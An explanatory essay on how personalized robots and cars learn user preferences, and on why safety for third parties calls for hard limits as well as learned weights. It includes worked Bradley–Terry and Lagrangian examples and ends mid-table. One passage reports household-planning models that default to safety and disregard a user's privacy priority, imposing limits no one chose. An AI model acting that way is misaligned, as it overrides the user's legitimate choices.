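# Limits on Robot Personalization: Safety Constraints and the Interests of Other People

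## What is robot personalization, and why does it need limits?

Robot personalization means changing a robot's behaviour to suit one person. For example, a car might brake the way its driver likes, or a feeding robot might remember which sauce a diner wants. The user is the person whose preferences the robot learns and serves, whether or not they own it. A third party is anyone else the robot's actions affect, such as a guest, a neighbour or a pedestrian. The maker is the company that designs the robot and is responsible for its software.

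Researchers define personalization differently. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) use the term for a robot that infers what one person is like and updates that picture over time. They distinguish this from customization, where the user sets the robot up by hand, and from adaptation, where the robot responds to its surroundings without a model of the individual, as when it lowers its voice in a noisy room. They grant that real systems mix all three. For discussing limits, it makes more sense to count both settings and learning as personalization, because a user can make a robot move at the same unsafe speed by adjusting a slider or by praising fast deliveries for a month.

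Home robots that learn in this way are mostly still in laboratories. Merritt (2026) reported in *Fortune* that 1X had opened preorders for Neo, a humanoid that does simple chores, at $20,000 or $499 a month. According to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026), Figure, another humanoid maker, announced in September 2026 that its robots had completed 56% of household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) describes the normal practice as training the software beforehand and then freezing it, so most humanoids stop learning once they reach the customer. The research is further along. *PARAssist* (2026) lists earlier systems that learned a driving style from a user's choices between pairs of drives, or how someone likes to share the work of making a pizza by watching that person do their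 part.

### A hot drink in a corridor

A home robot might carry hot drinks from the kitchen to a user who works at the far end of a corridor that a small child also uses. The user likes coffee hot and dislikes waiting.

The robot in this example is carrying hot liquid, a common hazard for young children. Scalds from hot liquids account for over 60% of burns in children under five in high-income countries, according to *Burns in Early Childhood*, a 2025 medical review by Pelizzo, Calcaterra and colleagues. Spills usually happen when a child gets in the way of an adult carrying hot fluids or plays with the vessel, as *Comparison of accidental pediatric scald burns in a tertiary care center* describes.

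The robot chooses each action using a rule called its policy. The policy takes in data from cameras and other sensors and outputs the next movement, such as how fast to roll, how wide to take the corner, or whether to stop. Personalizing the robot means changing this rule or giving it an extra input that represents the user. *TacStyle* (2026), a paper on robots that work by touch, adds an input and writes the policy as π(a | s, θ), where a is the action, s the state of the task and θ the user's preferred style. The task is what the robot should do, and the style is how it should do it, for instance slowly or forcefully. In the corridor, the task is fixed, since the robot always carries the cup from the kitchen to the desk. Carrying hot coffee past a child involves some danger whoever the user is, and personalization can increase or reduce that danger only through the style.

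Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, similarly define a preference as a constraint on how a robot reaches a goal that doesn't replace the goal. They built a simulated test with 37 such preferences, including "speed up", and scored whether the robot finished the task separately from how closely it followed the preference. Before any training on preferences, the strongest model they tried finished 97.5% of the tasks that came with a preference about motion but scored only 24% on following the preference.

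A robot can learn from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the task. In the corridor, the user might steer the robot through a few trips by remote control. After Li and colleagues trained the model on demonstrations of the preferred behaviour, its preference score across all types rose from about 38% to 82%. When they rearranged the scene but kept the task and the preference the same, the score was 28%. Current methods can therefore learn how a person likes a task done quite well in a familiar simulated setting, but much less well outside it.

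### From choices to a reward

The other common method uses a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour. The robot tries to get the highest score it can. In the corridor example, the formula might add points for arriving soon and subtract points for spilling coffee. Such formulas are hard to write by hand. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, give the example of setting a table, where a good score would have to reflect the arrangement of the cutlery, care with fragile plates, speed, and the comfort of people nearby, who would not want a knife pointing at them.

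Preference learning estimates the reward function from a person's choices, corrections or ratings, so nobody has to write it by hand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, points out that choices between two options are the most common data because people find them easier to give than numerical scores and give them more reliably. For example, the robot makes two trips and the user picks one. After many such choices, a program looks for the reward function that best accounts for them.

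The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that people choose with some noise, and that the noise matters less the further apart the options are:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two trips. If they are equal, the formula gives a probability of one half. As R(A) rises further above R(B), the probability approaches one.

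Suppose A is a fast trip and B a slow one, and the user picks the fast trip 80% of the time. If d is the difference R(A) − R(B), then 0.8 = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), so 1 + exp(−d) = 1.25 and exp(−d) = 0.25. Hence d = ln 4, or about 1.39. The 4 is the odds, since the user chooses the fast trip four times for each time they choose the slow one. A user who picked the fast trip 90% of the time would have odds of nine to one and a difference of ln 9, or about 2.20.

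As Torne and colleagues describe, the program adjusts the reward function until the choices it predicts match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The function is usually a neural network that processes video or other sensor data, so it can also score trips the user never compared. Further training then produces a policy that earns a high reward.

Two properties of this procedure affect safety. The first is that maximizing the learned reward can make a robot always do what the user only usually did. The user chose the fast trip four times in five, but if those two trips are the only options, the robot takes the fast one every time. The user's occasional choice of the slow trip may have been noise, or it may have happened on days when the child was playing on the floor. A reward function with no input for the child cannot distinguish these cases.

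Predicted choices also depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to both changes none of them. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a learned reward "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The scale has no zero below which a trip becomes unacceptable. If a user compares two reckless trips and picks the less reckless one, the robot learns which is better but not that both are bad.

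Models other than Bradley–Terry can also fit such choices. *Robometer* (2026), a general-purpose reward model for robots, got better results with a network that takes both videos as input together and predicts the preferred one directly. Its agreement with the correct ranking of attempts rose from 0.33 to 0.66 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect. This method improves the fit but doesn't affect whose choices are used.

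### Where the child comes into it

In the corridor, all the choices are the user's. To see what follows, split the reward into two parts:

R(trip) = value of speed − w × danger to the child

The weight w is how much the user minds the danger. Suppose the fast trip scores 2 points more than the slow one for speed alone, but increases the danger to the child by a fixed amount. The table shows the results for four users who differ only in w.

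| Points the user takes off the fast trip for the child's danger | Reward difference, fast minus slow | Chance of picking the fast trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 88% |
| 0.61 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 2.00 | 0 | 50% |
| 3.39 | −1.39 | 20% |

The child faces the same danger from the fast trip in every row. Only the user's concern for the child varies, and the calculation counts the danger only through that concern. In the top row, the user's lack of concern means the danger to the child has no effect on the result.

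It is also impossible to infer from the choices alone how much weight a user gives the child. A difference of 1.39 fits a user who values speed at 2 points and gives up 0.61 of them for the child, but it fits equally well a user who values speed at 1.39 and never thinks about the child. Torne and colleagues address part of this problem. They observe that when one trip is faster and the other safer, there is no clear answer to which is better overall, so they let people judge speed, safety or carefulness separately and train the reward on each. That would distinguish the two users, but the safety judgement would still be the user's own, and how much it should count against speed would remain undecided.

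In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier personalization research and found that most of it models a single user. Their own system has a robot weigh the stated reasons of a caregiver and a care recipient who want different things during a frailty assessment. This is an advance for people who can both explain their reasons to the robot, but it doesn't help a toddler in a corridor, who can't explain, or a passer-by on the pavement, who will usually be gone before anyone asks.

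### Three kinds of danger

The corridor can go wrong in three ways, and they call for different answers.

The user may be the one in danger. Someone who insists that the robot carry a full mug at top speed may get coffee spilled on them. Andriella and colleagues mention a user with diabetes who wants the robot to let them eat many popsicles, and describe such cases as conflicts between a person's needs and preferences. They also warn that a robot that keeps overriding its user becomes paternalistic and loses the user's trust. Because these users are risking their own safety, their choices deserve some respect, even when they are poor ones.

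The danger may instead fall on a third party, as it does on the child. The user means no harm but gives the risk too little weight or none. Nobody has asked the child, who gains nothing from the coffee arriving sooner. The harm can also be non-physical. Andriella and colleagues point out that a robot that adapts to its main user may also collect data on relatives and visitors as it moves around the house.

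Finally, the user may want someone to get hurt. A user who dislikes their flatmate might enjoy seeing the robot charge at the flatmate with a full kettle. In the formula above, w is then negative, so danger adds to the reward. If the fast trip gains one point for the fright it causes, the difference in reward grows from 2 to 3 and the user picks the fast trip 95% of the time. Better learning helps with a careless user, because a robot that understood them fully might discover that they do care about the flatmate when reminded, but with a malicious user it makes the robot more harmful.

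### Soft and hard constraints

Engineers can build a safety requirement into a robot as a soft constraint or a hard constraint. A soft constraint is a penalty that a large enough benefit can outweigh. For example, the corridor robot might lose points for every second it moves quickly near the child. It would then slow down on most days but speed up when the user was in a great hurry. A hard constraint is a requirement that no benefit to the user can outweigh, so the robot keeps to a slow walking pace whenever the child is in the corridor, even if the coffee arrives late.

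Many designs use both weighted costs and fixed constraints. Nguyen and colleagues propose an objective for humanoids that keep learning after sale. It subtracts weighted costs for changing too quickly and for losing old skills, and separately requires the robot to stay within a safe set at every step. *Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) gives a feeding robot fixed constraints, such as avoiding collisions, and lets it personalize only among the plans that satisfy them. The robot can learn which sauce the diner prefers, or where to put the plate so that its arm does not block the view of the television. The paper notes that a robot with too many constraints cannot adapt, while one with too few can be dangerous.

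Hard limits can rule out a good deal of useful help. 1X has built its Neo robot not to pick up anything heavy, hot or sharp, according to *From AI Slop to Robotics Slop* in the newsletter Artificial Corner. Such a rule protects a child in the corridor, but it also prevents the robot from bringing anyone a hot drink, including a user who lives alone and cannot carry one.

### Where the user's say stops

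The central question is where a user's control over a robot should stop, and who decides. Users should clearly be free to choose the sauce on their food, but not to have the robot scald a flatmate. People disagree about cases where a user wants something reasonable, such as a quicker delivery, but some of the risk or inconvenience falls on others. The dispute already extends to public roads, where Tesla's speed settings let drivers choose how far to exceed the limit.

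The user, the maker or lawmakers could decide how far personalization should go. The user knows the household best but is also the one in a hurry. The maker can set limits before the robot is switched on, but has never seen this corridor and wants to sell robots. Lawmakers can speak for third parties, but usually in general terms and after the fact. Andriella and colleagues show that it is also unclear who is responsible once something has gone wrong, since the blame might lie with the developer, the provider, an engineering team or a user who adjusted the robot's behaviour.

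Some of these decisions are made by default. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten models of the kind that plan actions for household robots on more than 8,000 scenes in which the values of the people affected conflict. In one, there is water on a hallway floor and a woman crouches against the wall, crying. The robot can mop up the water or try to comfort her. When not told which value to put first, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and to neglect privacy. When told to prioritise a value that went against these tendencies, they chose the wrong action 80% of the time on average. The tendency towards safety may help the child in the corridor, but a robot that also disregards a user's reasonable request for privacy is enforcing a limit that neither the user nor any lawmaker chose, and that its maker may not know about.

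## How does a robot come to learn an unsafe preference?

Most unsafe preferences begin with ordinary behaviour. A user drives the way they always have, hurries on one bad morning, or approves a delivery that happened to go well, and the learning software turns that behaviour into a rule it follows later. A few users ask for a risky style outright. Most of the evidence comes from driving research, where simulators can record speeds, gaps and braking without putting anyone in danger.

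### Copying how someone drives

The most direct way to personalize a car is to record the user driving and train the car to imitate the recordings, including the user's bad habits. If the user usually follows too closely, the recordings show short gaps but don't indicate that the user would rather not pass on this habit.

Imitation also assumes that people want to be driven the way they drive. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of this in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* Fifteen students drove a simulated route and came back another day to ride through parts of it as passengers. Each experienced an aggressive driving style, a defensive one, another participant's and, without knowing it, their own. On average they preferred a more defensive style than their own. Yet in every task at least 80% chose the style they believed was closest to theirs, and between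 46% and 67% failed to recognise their real one.

Later simulator studies found a similar preference for caution. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024), 32 people rode along rural roads in four driving styles, one of which mimicked their own. They preferred a more passive style, and the data did not confirm that people like to be driven the way they drive. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people adjusted an automated car's settings. They chose a slower, smoother style with longer gaps than in their manual driving. The sample was small, but the evidence is useful because participants could tune the car instead of picking from a few ready-made styles.

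Other researchers found the opposite. In *Should my car drive as I do?*, Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues (2016) found that most drivers in their experiment preferred their own driving style or a similar one. Ma and Zhang (2021), in *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, put 16 aggressive and 16 defensive drivers in simulated cars that drove either aggressively or defensively. They concluded that drivers trust and accept a car more when its style matches theirs.

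The results disagree partly because of what the researchers measured. Ma and Zhang left out moderate drivers, and each participant rode in only one kind of car, so the experiment shows which drivers tolerate which cars but not which car people would choose. A survey, *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust on Trust towards Automated Vehicles*, suggests how both results can be true. Both careful and aggressive drivers trusted careful cars more than aggressive ones, but aggressive drivers trusted aggressive cars more than careful drivers did. Griesche and colleagues found that people liked their own style, but all their participants disliked styles with small safety margins and hard acceleration.

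The preference for caution may also fade. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, gave 103 people short written scenarios and asked how fast they would drive and how fast they would want an automated car to go. On highways and secondary roads people wanted the car to go about 3 km/h slower than they would. The gap depended on how far they trusted automated cars, on a scale from 1 to 5:

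preferred car speed − own speed = −9.83 + 2.01 × trust

Someone with the lowest trust would want an automated car to go almost 8 km/h slower than they drive, while someone with the highest trust would want almost the same speed. People answered the questionnaire only once, so their answers can't show whether individuals change over time. But if trust grows as people get used to automated cars, today's cautious preferences may not last.

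A car that imitates its user will therefore often drive less carefully than the user wants. This puts everyone at risk without any benefit, and makers can correct it by asking people how they want to be driven. However, all these studies asked only the people inside the car, and a pedestrian might have a different view of the right speed.

### One hurried morning

A car can learn from its user's overrides instead of imitating old recordings. An override is a user's action that replaces the robot's decision, such as pressing the accelerator. Each override suggests that the user didn't like what the car was doing, but it may mean only that the user was late or that their foot slipped.

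Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the carmaker Porsche, describe a system of this kind that they built in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. They started with a function already in production that uses map data to control a car's speed, slowing for bends and never exceeding the legal limit. They added an algorithm that changes the planned speed at particular places on a route. When a driver presses a pedal, the algorithm extends the correction back along the road, since people react late. It then averages the driver's speed with the planned speed, since people also overreact, and smooths the result. The new speed profile becomes the plan for the next drive.

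Forty-three regular users of driver assistance drove the ordinary version first and then the learning version in a moving simulator, on a 4.5 km rural road that passed through a village. Mean satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and satisfaction with the speeds rose from 3.06 to 4.14. The share of driving time with an intervention active fell from about 55% to 23%, partly because the researchers didn't count speed adjustments that the learning version had already adopted. They acknowledge that the fixed order may also have helped the learning version. Still, 40 of the 43 drivers rated its speeds higher, which practice alone is unlikely to explain.

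Neither the questionnaires nor the intervention rate measures safety. Suppose the limit in the village is 50 km/h and a driver who is late one morning holds the car at 60. Leaving aside the smoothing, the next plan is the average of the two speeds, 55 km/h. If the driver doesn't intervene again, the car drives through the village at 55 on every later trip. If the driver holds it at 60 on the next two trips, the plan rises to 57.5 and then 58.75. Averaging slows the drift but doesn't stop it. When the driver uses the speed lever instead of the pedal, the algorithm adopts the change in full. Schwager and colleagues confirm that the learned profile can take the car above the displayed legal speed, and drivers complained that nothing on the dashboard explained why.

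The system also learned from accidental interventions, and the affected drivers found it difficult and irritating to undo the effects. The researchers propose sorting interventions by cause and learning only from those that recur over several drives. That would exclude a slip of the foot or a single morning when the driver was running late. But someone who speeds through the village every day would still pass the test, because a lasting preference can be unsafe.

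### The accident that isn't in the data

Asking the user to compare recorded trips avoids both problems, since the user can judge calmly and doesn't have to demonstrate anything. But the comparisons can only cover what happened on those trips, and few trips include a serious accident.

Suppose a home robot can bring coffee through the living room instead of going round by the hall. The shortcut saves time but injures someone once in 10,000 trips. If each trip carries the same independent risk p, the chance that n trips include at least one injury is

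1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 200 trips, the chance is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. The table shows how slowly it grows at ten trips a day.

| Trips by the shortcut | Time needed | Chance of at least one injury |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 days | 2% |
| 1,000 | 100 days | 10% |
| 7,000 | about 2 years | 50% |
| 30,000 | about 8 years | 95% |

After 20 days, 98% of households would have only recordings of trips without an injury. The two routes seem to differ only in speed, so the user picks the shortcut, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it the higher reward. The learned reward includes no penalty for the shortcut's risk of injury. Yet 200 trips without an injury are weak evidence of safety. Even if the shortcut injured someone once in every 67 trips on average, a household would still have a 5% chance of seeing no injuries in 200 trips.

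Scoring outcomes directly doesn't help much. Suppose the shortcut earns 1 point for speed, an injury subtracts 50,000, and one trip in 10,000 causes an injury. The risk then subtracts 5 points per trip on average, so the shortcut is worth 1 − 5 = −4. A robot in a home without an injury estimates its value at +1. A robot in a home with one injury in 200 trips estimates it at 1 − 50,000/200 = −249. The estimates average out correctly over many homes, but every robot's own estimate is wrong, and nearly all of them overvalue the shortcut.

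This makes the problem worse for personalization than for other kinds of learning, because a personalized robot relies on data from one household. A maker who pooled 200 trips from each of 10,000 homes could estimate the risk well from the resulting two million trips, but by then the shortcut would have injured about 200 people.

A sensible user may see that the living room is dangerous and choose the hall. The user's comparisons then reflect the risk, but only as the user perceives it, and the user may underestimate it after watching the same 200 uneventful trips as the robot.

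A better approach is to count near misses, which can stand in for the accidents missing from the data. If the robot comes dangerously close to someone once in 100 trips, the chance of seeing at least one such event in 200 trips is about 87%. Somebody still has to decide how close counts as a near miss, and in some driving research that decision now depends on the user's style.

### Asking for an aggressive style

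Some systems let the user ask for riskier behavior directly. *Drive My Way* (2026) describes a driving model that follows conservative, neutral or aggressive instructions. To build such a system, researchers have to define aggressiveness in a form that a program can learn and score.

*STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) represents driving style as a single number, which the user sets with a slider from −1 to 1. Higher values produce more aggressive driving. The program learns the scale from pairs of driving examples using the Bradley–Terry formula, but the comparison is about which example is more aggressive rather than which one a person prefers. To save labour, the researchers use a scoring rule to make the comparisons. The rule gives more points for higher speed and heavier throttle. When another vehicle is within 20 metres, it adds points for closeness to that vehicle and for leaving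 the lane line, which the researchers treat as a sign of overtaking. The points for closeness are inversely proportional to distance, so halving the gap doubles them.

By turning up the slider, the user therefore also turns up how close the car gets to other cars. The scoring rule doesn't include pedestrians. The training data came from a simulator, where the researchers told drivers to vary their style, for example by turning left without slowing down despite oncoming traffic.

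Liu and colleagues measured safety as the share of each route the car completed safely, over 20 random simulated scenarios. Their method averaged 92.1%, compared with 83.4% for the next best learned method and 100% for an expert driver. That is a real gain for the people in the car. A crash with another vehicle would presumably lower the score, but forcing other vehicles to brake hard would not, as long as the car then drove on. The paper also reports only one average for the whole method, so readers can't tell how much safety the user gives up by moving the slider from −1 to 1.

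*StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) labelled nearly 30,000 real driving scenes from the United States and Singapore as aggressive, normal or conservative. The labels came from fixed rules about speed, acceleration and distance, combined with an AI model's analysis of the video, and people reviewed the difficult cases. A scene was labelled aggressive if either the rules or the model classified it that way. The labels describe what drivers did, but nobody asked the drivers whether they would want a car to do the same.

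The benchmark then scores how well a driving model matches a given style. It scores collisions and staying on the drivable area the same way for every style, but its near-miss threshold depends on the style. The threshold is set in time to collision, the number of seconds until the car is predicted to hit something. A planned path passes if that time is at least 1.2 seconds for a conservative driver, 1.0 for a normal one and 0.8 for an aggressive one. For a car closing on a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h, those times correspond to about 17, 14 and 11 metres. A path with a predicted collision in 0.9 seconds fails for a normal user and passes for an aggressive one. Hao and colleagues explain the different thresholds as a matter of personal risk tolerance, but the people in the other vehicle are in the same danger either way.

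The progress score has a similar effect. It compares how far the car travels in four seconds with how far the human driver went in the same scene:

score = max(1 − 1.2 × ((car's distance − human's distance) / tolerance)², 0)

The tolerance is 6 metres when the human covered between 24 and 40 metres. Suppose an aggressive driver covered 30 metres, at an average of 27 km/h, on a road inside a hospital's grounds. A car that covers 25 metres, at 22.5 km/h, scores 0.17 out of 1. A car that went 5 metres further than the driver would lose just as many points, but when the driver was going too fast, the more careful car is still marked down. This could happen often on such internal roads, where the researchers labelled 37.3% of scenes aggressive. They describe the aggressive driver in their internal-road example as "ignoring potential sudden pedestrian emergence".

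The results suggest that driving style has a modest effect on safety. When Hao and colleagues forced their best model to drive conservatively in every scene, its collision score was 98.23 out of 100, compared with 97.38 when they forced it to drive aggressively. The shortfall from a perfect score grew by almost half, from 1.77 to 2.62 points. Even the aggressive setting did better than the same model trained without style labels, which scored 96.66, so adding a style input doesn't by itself make a car more dangerous. But the simulated traffic only replays recorded movements, so the benchmark can't show how others would react to the car, such as a cyclist swerving out of the way.

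### When the preference is for force

A style can also determine how hard a home robot pushes, as with the forceful style in *TacStyle*. Nguyen and colleagues list force and touch measurements and human feedback among the kinds of experience a humanoid could use to improve itself after it is sold. A humanoid that learned from both the measurements and the feedback could learn to treat firm contact as something its user likes. If the user praised it for scrubbing pans hard, the learned preference would make it apply more force.

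That preference is harmless with a pan, but it could make the robot grip too hard when it helps the user's elderly father out of a chair. The danger depends on how widely the software applies what it has learned. Liu and colleagues found a related problem with their slider: the same value could mean full acceleration at the start of a drive and a slow turn at an intersection. They treat this as an inconvenience for drivers, who may have to keep adjusting the slider. With a robot that touches people, the mismatch could cause an injury before anyone could correct it.

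The preference could also persist for some time. Nguyen and colleagues describe a scheme in which the robot's policy stays fixed while the robot acts and changes only in a slower loop that runs over hours to months. Unless something else limited the force, a week of praise for hard scrubbing could affect every contact until the next update.

### Would better inference remove the problem?

An optimist might reply that all these failures happen because the robot misunderstands the user. On this view, people don't want to be driven dangerously, so a robot that worked out what they really wanted would be safe.

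The driving studies give this reply some support. Many participants wanted a car that drove more carefully than they did, so a robot that asked them what they wanted would do better than one that copied their driving. The robot would also have to infer whether a driver's behavior reflected a lasting preference or only that the driver was running late or their foot had slipped, and Schwager and colleagues have a plausible plan for doing this.

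The reply is weaker for rare accidents. A robot could know exactly how much its user minds an injury and still not know that the shortcut causes an injury once in every 10,000 trips. That risk is a fact about the living room, so the robot can't learn it by paying more attention to the user.

It fails for users who know about the risk to others and accept it. As in the corridor, danger to a child counts only as much as the user minds it. If a user gives that danger a tenth of its full weight, the shortcut's average injury penalty falls from 5 points to 0.5. That is less than the 1 point gained in speed, so a robot that has learned the user's preferences perfectly will take the shortcut every time, and one that overestimated the user's concern for the child would be safer.

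Many such users probably don't really want this, and would care about the child after thinking about it properly. When Delmas and colleagues told participants to assume there would be no penalties for speeding, the average speed they gave for driving in town in clear weather was still only about 49 km/h. But some people will have thought about it and still prefer the shortcut. To protect the child from them, the robot would have to give the child's safety more weight than its user does. How much more is a moral judgement that can't be derived from the user's data.

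## Should safety be a cost to weigh or a limit to obey?

Once someone has decided how much the child's safety should count, an engineer still has to build that decision into the robot as either a soft constraint, which penalizes danger, or a hard constraint, which limits it. The two can produce identical behaviour for one user and very different behaviour for the next, so the choice matters more for a robot that adapts to people than for one that treats everyone the same.

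### The same trade-off written twice

Let R(π) be the average reward per trip under policy π, and C(π) the average danger per trip. The soft form is

maximize R(π) − w × C(π)

Here w is a price that the maker puts on danger, whatever the user's own concern for the child.

The usual limit form is a constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, give the standard definition, in which the robot has a reward to maximize and one or more costs, each with a budget, and may use only policies whose expected costs stay within the budgets. With one cost and a budget d, the problem is

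maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

A formula called the Lagrangian connects the two forms:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

The number λ, which can't be negative, is the Lagrange multiplier. A policy loses λ points for each unit of danger over the budget and gains λ points for each unit under it. For a given λ, the amount λ × d is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest L also has the highest R − λC, which is the soft form with w = λ.

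A weight reproduces a limit when the behaviour it favours uses up exactly the budget. To see why, suppose policy π* is best at price w and C(π*) = d. For any other policy π,

R(π) − w × C(π) ≤ R(π*) − w × d

and therefore

R(π) ≤ R(π*) − w × (d − C(π))

If π stays within the limit, d − C(π) is zero or more, so π's reward can't exceed that of π*. Therefore π* is the best policy under the limit as well as under the penalty.

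Such a weight usually exists in theory. For any λ, the highest value of L is at least as high as the best reward available within the budget, because the extra term never lowers the score of a policy within the budget. The λ that makes this ceiling lowest gives the tightest estimate, and any remaining difference between the ceiling and the true best reward is the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare. Their proof uses the fact that any two policies can be blended into a third whose average reward and danger lie between theirs. The graph of the best reward for each budget therefore has no dents, and a straight line can touch it at any point without crossing it. The slope of that line is λ, the extra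 reward gained by allowing one more unit of danger.

When the best policy blends two routes, a penalty on danger is not enough to make the robot choose that blend. Suppose the hall route earns 1 point with no danger, the living-room route earns 3 points with 2 units of danger, and the limit is an average of 1 unit per trip. The best policy within the limit takes the living room on half of all trips. If the robot instead subtracts a penalty for each unit of danger, it always takes the living room when the penalty is below 1 point and always takes the hall when it is above 1. The right penalty is exactly 1, but every mixture of the two routes then scores the same, so the robot has no reason to split its trips evenly.

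Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty in a simple patrol task. An agent had to spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much as possible in a third place. No fixed weights singled out a policy that did this. Their solution keeps adjusting the weights while the agent is working, so that the agent switches between policies that each break the requirements but together satisfy them on average over time. That is fine for a patrol, but in the corridor the robot would be too dangerous for some periods and compensate later by being extra cautious.

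Matching a safety limit with a weight also depends on knowing how the world responds to the robot's actions. If the robot knows only a range of possible responses and has to plan for the worst, the gap between the two approaches can be more than zero, and then no weight reproduces the limit. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a worked example.

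### Keener users buy more danger

A single speed is enough to show how the two forms treat different users. Suppose a user values a speed of v metres per second at a × v points, so a is how keen they are on speed. Let the danger be v², since the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. At price w, the robot maximizes

a × v − w × v²

The slope of this expression is a − 2wv. Setting it to zero gives the chosen speed, v = a / (2w). The table compares a weight of w = 1 with a speed limit of 1 m/s.

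| Keenness a | Speed at price w = 1 | Danger at that speed | Speed under the limit | Price that would give 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m/s | 0.25 | 1 m/s | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 m/s | 1 | 1 m/s | 1 |
| 4 | 2 m/s | 4 | 1 m/s | 2 |
| 10 | 5 m/s | 25 | 1 m/s | 5 |

With a fixed penalty weight, the user with a = 4 gets twice the speed of the user with a = 2 and exposes the child to four times the danger. Holding both users to 1 m/s requires a weight of 2 for the first and 1 for the second. A maker who relied on penalties would have to raise the weight in proportion to each user's keenness, and a personalized robot might revise its estimate of that keenness every week.

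Under a limit, training can find the right price automatically. The standard method raises λ when danger exceeds the budget and lowers it when there is room to spare:

new λ = max(0, λ + step × (danger − budget))

For the user with a = 4, a danger budget of 1, a step of 0.1 and a starting λ of 1, the robot first moves at 2 m/s. That puts the danger 3 units over budget, so λ rises to 1.3. The speed then falls to 1.54 m/s, λ rises to 1.44, and the speed falls to 1.39 m/s. λ settles at 2 and the speed at 1 m/s. The robot moves too fast until then, which is a good reason to do this training in a simulator. In more complicated problems, the multiplier also adjusts late. Belouadah and colleagues describe the result as unsafe behaviour while the multiplier is too small, excessive caution once it has grown too large, and swings between the two.

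The row for a = 1 shows a weakness of limits. With the fixed penalty on danger, 0.5 m/s would be enough for that user, but a robot with only a limit goes at 1 m/s, because the user values any extra speed and danger below the limit carries no penalty. A maker can avoid this by using both, penalizing danger up to the limit and never letting the robot exceed it. The four users would then get 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 m/s.

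Treating safety as a penalty to weigh against the user's preferences can reasonably be defended. If someone gains a great deal from speed, it may be better overall to let them have more of it, as long as the penalty fully reflects the harm. However, the penalty is only a subtraction in the robot's calculation, and it doesn't compensate the child for a higher risk of being scalded. The defence also requires measuring the user's gains and the child's injuries in the same units, which means comparing one person's welfare with another's.

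### The units of a learned reward

Even someone willing to make that comparison would run into a problem with how robots learn rewards. The Bradley–Terry model in its fuller form includes a number β for how consistently the person chooses:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(A) − R(B))))

If R doubles and β halves, every predicted choice stays the same, so comparisons alone can't determine the scale of the reward. Engineers usually set β to 1, which fixes the scale by convention and in effect measures reward in units of the user's inconsistency.

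Suppose two users want the fast trip equally, but one often answers questions while distracted. The distracted user picks the fast trip 80% of the time and the attentive user 90%. By the earlier calculation, the learned advantages of the fast trip are about 1.39 and 2.20 points. If the maker subtracts a fixed safety cost of 1.8 points for the fast trip, the robot goes slowly for the distracted user but fast for the attentive one, which puts the child in the attentive user's home in more danger because that user paid attention to the questions.

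A user who picks the fast trip every time causes a worse problem. A larger learned difference always fits these choices better, so no finite value fits best. The value the software settles on depends on when training stops and on technical settings that keep it small. These arbitrary details therefore determine whether a safety cost of 1.8 points outweighs the learned difference.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) write in *Position*, a paper on deep learning in general, that "a coefficient has no meaning on its own." A limit on speed or collisions doesn't have this problem. If the learned reward doubles, the ranking of the permitted policies stays the same, and only the multiplier changes, doubling too. In the speed example, a rise in a from 2 to 4 could mean that the user had become keener or that an engineer had rescaled the reward. In either case, the robot would double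 its speed under a fixed coefficient but not under the limit.

### When the user's words set the price

*Drive My Way* shows what happens when a system lets both the price and the limit follow the user. Its reward for driving is

w_s × safety + w_e × efficiency + w_c × comfort

The safety term is 1 if the time to collision is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. A language model uses the user's instruction, such as "I'm in a rush", and a description of the scene to propose the three weights, the threshold and a preferred speed. Its initial values fall within preset bounds for each style, and experts then review them. An aggressive instruction raises the weight on efficiency and lowers the time-to-collision threshold. The user's instruction can therefore change both the weight given to safety and which situations the system treats as safe.

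The researchers tested the system in a simulator and ended each route at the first collision. They also tried a version that fixed the weights at 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 but still changed the thresholds with the instruction.

| Version | Instruction | Routes completed successfully | Overall driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing weights | Conservative | 71.56% | 82.72 |
| Changing weights | Aggressive | 67.36% | 79.50 |
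| Fixed weights | Conservative | 71.05% | 81.48 |
| Fixed weights | Aggressive | 70.97% | 82.19 |

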